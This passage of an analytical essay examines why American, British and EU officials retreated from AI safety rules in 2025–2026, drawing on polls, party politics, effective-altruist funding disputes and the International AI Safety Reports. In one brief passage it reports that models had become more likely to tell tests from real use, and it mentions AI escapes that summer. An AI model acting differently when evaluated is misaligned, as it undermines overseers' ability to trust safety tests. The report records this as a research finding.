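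His later arguments relied on other terms in the decision rule. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by effective altruist donors (Fortune, 2025). Even if he was right about the money, that would explain why people were afraid without showing that they were mistaken. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race (Fortune, 2026), which is an argument about cost. He has since insisted that existing liability laws give companies enough reason to minimise harm, The Straits Times reported. If so, a new rule would remove little additional risk.

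### Britain and the European Commission

The British evidence points more clearly to a change of priority. When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name in February 2025, he said its work would not change. He described the new focus as protecting the public from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life, and linked it to the government's plans for growth. He did not claim that frontier models were safer than expected.

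His Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, so a change of party cannot explain why its ministers delayed those rules. New evidence could have changed their minds, but they did not cite any.

Ursula von der Leyen's statements are an even better test, because she was president of the European Commission throughout. In September 2023 she quoted to the European Parliament a warning, signed by leading researchers and executives, that AI might cause human extinction. At the Paris summit she said that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to cut red tape, according to Adamson and Madhani. Three months later, at a conference on the EU budget, she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026.

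Von der Leyen made her forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, not to assess risk, and she may have been wrong about the date. But someone who expects human-level AI 24 years sooner has little reason to think its dangers are more remote. Her enthusiasm for simpler rules grew anyway, which shows that a leader can think powerful AI is closer and still want to regulate it less.

### The International AI Safety Reports

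Governments also had a shared scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which they had commissioned at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition, and some 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. That edition came out in January 2025, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order and shortly before the Paris summit.

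The experts agreed that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but they disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They had more evidence on misuse, including signs that new models could give better instructions for some steps in making biological weapons.

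The second edition, published in February 2026, contained more evidence of danger. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety. The experts still thought current systems could not cause a full loss of control, but they saw early signs of some of the relevant abilities.

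Neither edition gives an agreed value for p, the probability of catastrophe. The reports express their contributors' views, and governments that nominated experts did not have to accept the findings. But they are the closest thing to an official risk assessment from before and after the turn, and the later one is no milder. Most of the dangers they describe do not depend on the rapid take-off that Sacks thought had not happened.

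No known assessment from Washington, London or Brussels lowered the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe. If new evidence had persuaded these governments that the danger was smaller, they could easily have defended the change of policy by publishing it. The British government, which hosted the report's secretariat, kept supporting an assessment that pointed the other way. The lack of a lower estimate from Washington is harder to interpret, because the new administration may have considered the question settled or never asked its experts.

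### Trump and the "hoax"

Trump was far more direct on 10 September 2026, when journalists asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to The Straits Times. He said he was concerned instead that America would be in a very bad position if it did not win at AI, and he estimated that it led China by about a year.

Four days later, after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, Trump wrote that the idea of AI conquering the world and wiping out humanity was a "HOAX", according to IBTimes Australia's *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*. He then telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology conference (see also Kobie, 2026, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*).

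Taken literally, these statements put the probability of an AI takeover at or near zero, but Trump qualified them in the same call. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reported him saying "We have to be a little bit careful" and that things had to be done "prudently", although that didn't mean stopping an industry. He also praised data centres for making people and states wealthy and accused critics of playing into China's hands. Even while he denied the danger, much of what he said was about the drawbacks of acting on it.

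The way Trump uses the word "hoax" is another reason not to take it literally. Basu (2026) pointed out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump placed fears about AI alongside climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. The impeachments happened, so he does not use the word only for things he thinks are imaginary. He seems to mean an accusation or cause that he considers illegitimate and aimed at him. Basu thinks Trump now sees the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

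Trump became more dismissive in September 2026, which would be odd if he had been responding to new evidence, because the escapes and hacks of that summer were reasons to worry more. In public, he mainly questioned who gained from the warnings and gave little reason to think they were false. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Trump Handlers Cut Event* that later that month he abruptly ended a session with the press when a reporter began to challenge the claim.

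There is also little sign that he had once believed in the risk of an AI takeover and changed his mind. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI executives showed him a video-making tool in June 2024, and that he asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him. Impersonation is a real security concern, but much narrower than an AI takeover.

### How far public words reveal belief

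In June 2026 Vance told Douthat, in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, that he gives the president his honest opinion in private and supports the president's decision in public once it is made. He was talking about the Iran war, and Douthat believed he was defending a policy he had privately opposed. Vance did not think it would be appropriate to "whine publicly" about a presidential decision. If he follows the same rule on AI, his speeches show what the administration had decided but are only weak evidence of his own estimate of the risk.

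Officials can reveal more by what they propose in private, where they have less reason to perform. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding unknown weaknesses in software. Anonymous sources told The Straits Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then pushed for stronger protections. Vance was among the officials who had suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose information. Biden had used the same law for the reporting duty that Trump revoked.

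Vance told Douthat that anonymous reports like these always leave out important context. The Pentagon had just threatened to use the Defense Production Act in a contract dispute with Anthropic, so some officials may have cared more about control over the company than about safety. Still, the reports suggest that a few senior people took the danger of cyberattacks more seriously after seeing Mythos, with no election in between. In June the Commerce Department even imposed export controls on Anthropic for a few weeks, citing national security.

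Policy changed much less than these officials wanted. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House had considered a 90-day review of frontier models, but that Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was too long in AI and that China would race ahead. The order Trump signed on 2 June instead asked companies to share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

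A refusal to regulate shows only that officials thought the risk was too low to justify the measure. If they expected the measure to do enormous damage, they could refuse it and still consider the risk serious. Agreeing to even an undemanding, voluntary review suggests that they thought the risk was above zero, because someone certain that it was zero would have no reason to want a review. The June order was mainly about cyberattacks, however, so it is weak evidence of whether Trump believed there was any risk of an AI takeover.

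In May, Trump told reporters why he had rejected an earlier draft, which Sacks had telephoned him to stop. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to The Straits Times. He was objecting to the measure's drawbacks, four months before he called the danger a hoax.

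## How AI safety came to be seen as a Democratic cause

Politicians can also turn against a safety rule because they associate it with their opponents, even if they have no view on how likely a catastrophe is or what the rule would cost. If this happened to AI safety in the United States, Republicans may have abandoned it without ever judging the risk.

Political scientists call the signals party leaders send about where their side stands "elite cues". Few voters know whether a company should have to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and checking what a trusted politician thinks is much quicker than spending days forming their own view. Supporters then move towards the leader's position, while opponents often move away from it. Legislators also follow cues on technical subjects, and they risk losing a primary election if they cross their leader. Cues should matter most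 on subjects people know and care little about, and least where they already hold strong views.

Trump's endorsement can sway his supporters even on policies that would cost them money. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised experiment by Politico and the pollster Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. Endorsements from other Republican politicians had a smaller effect, less than half as large on some measures. The experiment didn't cover AI, but most people have weaker views on AI rules than on their own taxes, so Trump should be able to move opinion on AI at least as easily.

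### What made AI votes partisan in the states

AI did not start out as a party issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Large majorities of both parties also considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

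Jacobson and her colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed, and Idaho's is the most useful example. In 2019 a Republican state representative proposed a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. His bill required proof that the software was free from bias. Other legislators disputed that there was any racial bias to remove, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. He then dropped the requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the revised bill unanimously.

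Similar disputes followed in Illinois and Colorado. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The following year, the state restricted facial recognition with support from some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance law.

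The two Colorado bills differed in more than their treatment of race. Ten insurance associations testified against the first or asked for radical changes, while six academics supported the second and the industry hardly resisted it. None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk. But in Idaho the legislature and the sponsor stayed the same, and the opposition disappeared once the sponsor removed the bias requirement. This is fairly good evidence that Republicans could accept AI rules as long as the rules weren't tied to an argument about race.

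### From Biden's order to the Republican platform

In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 combined safety reporting requirements with instructions on equity and civil rights. These were in separate parts of the order, so a later president could have kept one and cancelled the other, but some conservatives saw them as a single project. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, counted 57 "censorship initiatives" under Biden, and MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025) lists the whole order as one of them.

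In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced an example of what these critics feared. When users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War, it drew Black and Asian people. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

Biden's order had not required any of this, and the pictures had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. But companies use similar methods to change whom a model draws and to stop it from helping someone build a weapon. In both cases they train or instruct the model to answer differently than it otherwise would. Someone who had just watched a company do this for political reasons could easily suspect the same motive behind other safeguards.

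Catastrophic risk became caught up in the dispute about bias in July 2024, when the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's entire executive order on AI, not just its equity instructions. Republicans complained of bias and said the order also hindered innovation. They promised to replace it with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention the order's safety reports, but any Republican who wanted to keep them now had to defend part of an order that the party had promised to abolish.

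### Censorship and the word "safety"

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas extended the complaint to the testing of AI models. In late 2024 he asked the Justice Department to look into foreign influence on American AI policy. He objected that Biden's officials were working with Britain and the European Union without explicit direction from Congress. His first example was an agreement to align how the United States and Britain evaluated AI models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* presents this cooperation alongside European pressure on social media companies and "censorship-enabling restrictions" under Biden. The British and American institutes were planning to test models for dangerous capabilities, which has little to do with censorship.

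Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. In April he began investigating the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had received federal money. His main grievance was an early version of a Texas bill, written by a Republican, that would have made developers liable for "algorithmic discrimination". According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the bill contained "so-called 'safety' standards that aligned with Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Cruz's letter to the nonprofit blurred the distinction between catastrophe and discrimination, saying that the group had advocated laws against AI bias "with the goal of preventing 'catastrophic events'" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

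Kraus thinks this belief was common in some Republican circles, where "AI safety" sounded like a euphemism for left-wing social policy. He acknowledges that it had some basis, because people sometimes used the term for work on misinformation and diversity. The G7's code of conduct, for example, covers those subjects as well as biological weapons. Trump's officials might therefore distrust a whole document because of a few passages.

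By then, the association had also changed the language of government scientists. The AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of more than 280 organisations, according to a NIST notice. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that NIST sent them a revised research agreement in early March 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* says NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It asked them instead to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

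*AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) traces the wording to the order Trump signed in January, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The phrase "human flourishing" appeared earlier, in the platform, so a campaign promise had become part of a technical agreement within eight months.

The edit may not have changed anyone's research very much, since it concerned a list of skills. But NIST had put "AI safety" in the same category as "AI fairness" and deleted both. A few weeks earlier, Britain's institute had separated the two more clearly, dropping only its work on bias. Outside groups were also pressing NIST. On 7 March, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, requested all messages between the US institute's staff and consortium members that contained words from a list beginning with "misinformation".

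### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025, Trump's officials began to separate AI safety from diversity again. Their AI Action Plan proposed deleting misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. According to Kraus, the plan also criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". But the officials also asked for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they evidently distinguished such tests from diversity programmes.

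Trump signed an order against "woke AI" on the day the White House published the plan. It requires companies that sell AI to the federal government to remove "ideological agendas" from their models, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The order bars federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, which it defines to include critical race theory, "transgenderism", and diversity, equity and inclusion. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said.

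The order calls these ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI". Safety researchers had long used "existential" to mean the possible end of humanity, and Trump's officials now used it for the politics of a chatbot's answers. The order does not address catastrophic risk. It regulates what agencies buy and does not stop them from testing whether a model could help make a pathogen.

AI safety was therefore most strongly seen as a Democratic cause between the Republican platform of July 2024 and the NIST agreement of March 2025. After that, Trump's officials could distinguish concerns about bias from concerns about catastrophe when they wanted to. They still did not bring back the mandatory safety reports, although the complaint about bias had never been a good argument against requiring them.

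### What Republican voters thought

Before the 2024 election, there was no sign that ordinary Republicans were much less worried about AI than Democrats, or much less keen on rules, as we would expect if they had learned to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Time reported that 80% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats wanted American policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. The figures came from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants more regulation, so the question may have been worded in a way that encouraged agreement, but that should have affected both parties.

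The Pew Research Center has the best data on changes over time, because it has asked people since 2021 whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose by 5. We would expect this if voters took cues from political leaders, since a Republican president had embraced AI. However, Republicans had been the more concerned party in 2023, so the change only brought the two parties level.

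Party made a bigger difference to whom people trusted to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do it effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats trusted the European Union than trusted the United States.

Later polls show a similar pattern. Democrats and Republicans differ by less than 10 points when pollsters ask about protecting people, as in polls by Gallup (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*) and Fox News (2026). The gap was slightly wider when the AI Policy Institute asked about government reviews of new models, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

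The gap was wider still in three polls that asked for views on regulation or the pace of AI development: Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, and the AP-NORC survey reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). UDN's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026) gives the size of the Reuters/Ipsos sample.

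| What people agreed with | When and who | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Protecting the public interest should come first | May 2026, voters | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News |
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 2025, adults | 88% | 79% | 9 | Vigers and Lall |
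| A formal review process for models before wide release | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 76% | 64% | 12 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| Stricter government regulation of AI | Early October 2026, 3,526 registered voters | 80% | 61% | 19 | CNA |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing "too fast" | October 2026, adults | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 | Los Angeles Times |

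About half of Republicans or more gave the cautious answer to every question. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but their wording helps to explain the gaps. Whether the government has done "too little" is partly a question about Trump, whom Republicans have a reason to judge favorably. The word "regulation" also raises the old argument about the size of government, which divided state legislators well before Biden's order. A Republican can dislike the word and still consider AI dangerous. The Gallup question combines AI safety with data security, and some people may care only about their data.

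The parties also differ on China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents disagreed about whether to slow down and risk falling behind China, and Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found a clear party difference on this trade-off. Many Republican voters seem to hold roughly the position that Vance took in Paris, accepting that the risk is real but considering something else more important.

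Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on the issue, and that only about half of each party's supporters think their own side would handle it better. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in September 2026, so opinion may have been shifting towards the Democrats by then. If so, Republican leaders were ceding the issue even though most of their own voters wanted stricter rules.

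The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, which shows how partisan answers become when a question names the candidates.

Company reputations also give some evidence that voters take cues from party leaders. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026, according to Axios (2026). But Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company is more closely associated with safety and had a public fight with the Trump administration that year. If Republicans simply followed their leaders, they should have turned against Anthropic.

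### The Republicans who opposed a ban on state laws

Republican state legislators were also less hostile to AI rules than the White House was. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills that would require frontier developers to publish their safety practices, including the ones that became law in California and New York. These bills deal with catastrophic risk much more directly than the Idaho or Colorado laws do. Democrats introduced four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both parties, which suggests that Republicans in the states didn't consider AI safety a Democratic cause.

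The most famous vote came early on 1 July 2025, when the Senate removed a provision against state AI laws from Trump's budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. House Republicans had put a ten-year suspension of most state AI laws into the bill, and Cruz had rewritten it for the Senate so that states which regulated AI would lose access to some federal broadband money. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* credits an "uproar" from state advocates for the removal.

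Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the matter. Her state has many musicians and had passed a law to protect their voices from AI imitation. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year suspension with exceptions for artists and children's safety online, but withdrew her support a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak. She argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own protections. Josh Hawley of Missouri had already offered to introduce an amendment against the suspension, and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it as an attack on states' rights.

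Few of these objections concerned catastrophe. The closest came from Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia. She had voted for the House bill without noticing the suspension, and said afterwards that she would have opposed it. She defended states' rights, and also argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that restricting the states could be dangerous.

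The margin also exaggerates the opposition. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the suspension was bound to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Some senators who voted with him would have accepted a ban on state laws in another form. But Republican leaders could not unite their party behind a measure the AI industry wanted, which would be surprising if Republicans had come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause. Republican voters were not asking for the ban either. In June 2026, only 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

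Hawley, a Republican, soon went further than Biden, whose White House had only asked developers to submit their models to government tests before release. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require such tests for the most advanced models, including tests for loss of control. The bill did not pass.

### How much party coding explains

AI safety's association with Democrats explains Trump's first day in office well. He revoked Biden's AI order because his party had promised to, and the promise did not distinguish between the safety reports the order required and its instructions on equity. Revoking it did not require anyone to conclude that AI was safer than Biden thought. The association also explains why NIST deleted the word "safety", and why Trump's officials removed work on fairness but kept tests for biological weapons.

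Cues from party leaders explain voters' positions much better than they explain the leaders' own later refusal to adopt binding rules, because cues travel from leaders to voters. Nor was Trump following his supporters. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". If Trump's endorsement can persuade people to pay higher taxes, it could surely have persuaded them to accept safety tests that most of them already wanted.

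The explanation also doesn't fit the Democrats' record well. Newsom vetoed California's main AI safety bill in 2024 even though his party had passed it, which should have been harder for him to do if Democrats considered AI safety their cause.

A few people in the White House can block stricter AI rules even if many Republican voters and legislators want them, because the president can veto a bill. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, and names Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans pushing for action. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, which he considers very hard to achieve even after the Democrats' victory in the midterms.

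## The backlash against effective altruism in AI policy

Donors linked to effective altruism had funded much of the early research and advocacy on AI risk. From late 2023, opponents of AI safety rules attacked these donors and cited their funding as a reason to distrust the proposals. Officials who accepted this argument could have turned away from AI safety because they distrusted its advocates, regardless of their views on the risk or which party had proposed the rules.

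### Who paid for the early work

Many effective altruists focused on AI risk because extinction would be an enormous loss and few people were working to prevent it. Their largest donor in this field was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million in AI safety grants between 2017 and 2024, or roughly 12% of everything it gave, according to Longterm Wiki, which relies on an analysis from the forum LessWrong.

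Some of the money went to think tanks and nonprofits that advise officials in Washington. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) gives these sums:

| Date | Recipient of Open Philanthropy's money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, for work on AI safety | $30 million |
| Before its 2019 launch | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million |
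| 2021 | CSET again | $42 million |
| 2022 | First fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk | $5.2 million |
| April 2023 | RAND, a think tank, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million |
| May 2023 | RAND again, for research on biosecurity | $10 million |

Horizon, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, drew the most criticism because its fellows worked inside the government. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to public offices. By October 2023, Horizon had fellows at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and in several Senate offices. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need a licence to develop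 advanced AI.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow too, although Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. These three and Chuck Schumer later wrote the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap. It contained no licensing scheme and no new safety duties, so if the donors who helped pay for the fellows were trying to buy regulation, they got very little of it from the three senators.

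### How the money became an argument

The first prominent critics of the network wanted more regulation of AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shared that worry. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and was funding people who might write laws about those companies.

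Conservatives later took up the same complaint, but they used it to attack the people warning about catastrophe, where it had originally been a call to pay attention to other harms. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats Stretton's 2023 remarks word for word.

The OpenAI board made effective altruism much more notorious on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, worked at CSET and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Another, Tasha McCauley, also had ties to the movement. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and both women left the board.

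Many investors saw the dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists to stop a successful company from building AI. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. But by then the story had made people in Silicon Valley afraid to put safety advocates in charge.

The new US AI Safety Institute faced similar suspicions. In December 2023, senior Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee questioned how the institute was choosing recipients for research grants, after reports that RAND might receive one. In March 2024, anonymous NIST employees objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with links to effective altruism. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him anyway.

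Critics of California's SB 1047 said the bill would serve a small network of donors and researchers and create business for them. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored the bill, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that offered AI safety testing. Hendrycks said he would give up his stake in the company. Governor Newsom did not mention this network when he vetoed the bill.

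### Secrecy, forecasts and protection for large firms

Critics often treated three complaints as one: that the network was secretive, that its forecasts were wrong, and that the rules it proposed would protect large companies from competitors. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

The complaint about secrecy has some basis. In April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another donor's network and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND explained that the draft was unfinished. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed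 ideological diversity. Horizon's director would not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

However, Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, and Horizon named its fellows' employers on its website. Other groups also pay for technical staff in Congress, which has too few of its own. The network disclosed much of its funding but less about its lobbying, so fuller disclosure would be a sensible remedy, though it would not help anyone judge whether the proposals were good.

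Venkatasubramanian called the movement's warnings about catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked what they were based on. The question is fair, because most of the warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. But a forecast that AI might kill everyone by 2030 cannot have failed by 2026, and the absence of a disaster would not disprove a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. The International AI Safety Reports also found growing evidence of some of the dangers, although their contributors disagreed about loss of control.

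Shared funding should affect how much weight officials give to agreement among experts. If five groups with the same donor all warn about the same danger, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent warnings, because the donor may have picked them for their views. Officials therefore have reason to consult experts the donor does not fund, but not to assume the danger is imaginary.

The argument that safety rules protect large firms depends on the kind of rule. A rule that cost every developer $5 million a year would take half of a startup's $10 million revenue, but less than 0.1% of a larger company's $7 billion. Raji made this argument against licensing, which she thought would entrench existing monopolies. Altman had himself asked Congress to require licences. Moskovitz had an early stake in Anthropic, though he promised to give any returns to philanthropy.

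An exemption for small firms changes the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The startup in the example would then pay nothing, and no company covered by the law would pay more than 1% of its revenue. Anthropic could still gain a little if it already did what the law required and its rivals did not. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if large developers expected the bill to protect them.

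### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks made the complaint about large firms from inside the White House. On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to write rules in its favour. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

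Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought Anthropic and the administration agreed on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei replied that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, held a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He added that the company had opposed only one proposal in Trump's budget bill, the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators had voted to remove.

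The vote is good evidence against the claim that one company was responsible for the states' interest in AI rules. Amodei was also persuasive about startups, many of which buy Anthropic's products. But he said almost nothing about catastrophe, and instead quoted Vance approvingly on getting the most good and the least bad out of AI. He seems to have thought that defending Anthropic's fears would not help the company with this administration.

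Sacks did not have to settle whether Anthropic was sincere. If its leaders believed their warnings, they had an honest reason to want rules, even rules that helped them. In November 2025 he turned from the company to its donors, calling them the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune reported that he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. He attributed the American figure to "propaganda money". The gap is very weak evidence of the donors' influence, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom and economic growth.

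The dispute was still going in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in a long post on X after an investor criticised it on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosted. By then Anthropic was also funding a campaign for AI rules, with contributions totalling $40 million according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). This gave its critics more reason to treat it as a political opponent.

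### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic and wrote that people at the leading companies "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that the thread drew more than 170 million views. According to Basu, the hosts of *All-In* spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

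amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article sympathetic to Sacks, sets out the case in detail. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so somebody had briefed the paper. Within 15 minutes, three professional advocates of AI regulation had shared the thread. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a vehicle for the donor Jaan Tallinn, had recommended $516,000 in 2025 for one advocate's employer, Encode AI, and more than $2 million for another's, the AI Futures Project. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. The article concedes that no document shows him directing anyone's post.

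Coxon also had older connections to these donors. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that he received a $20,000 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. He told Fox News that he had "not at all" worked with third parties on going public. But according to Asianet Newsable, the news site Pirate Wires found that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had tried to book him an interview for the day after he resigned.

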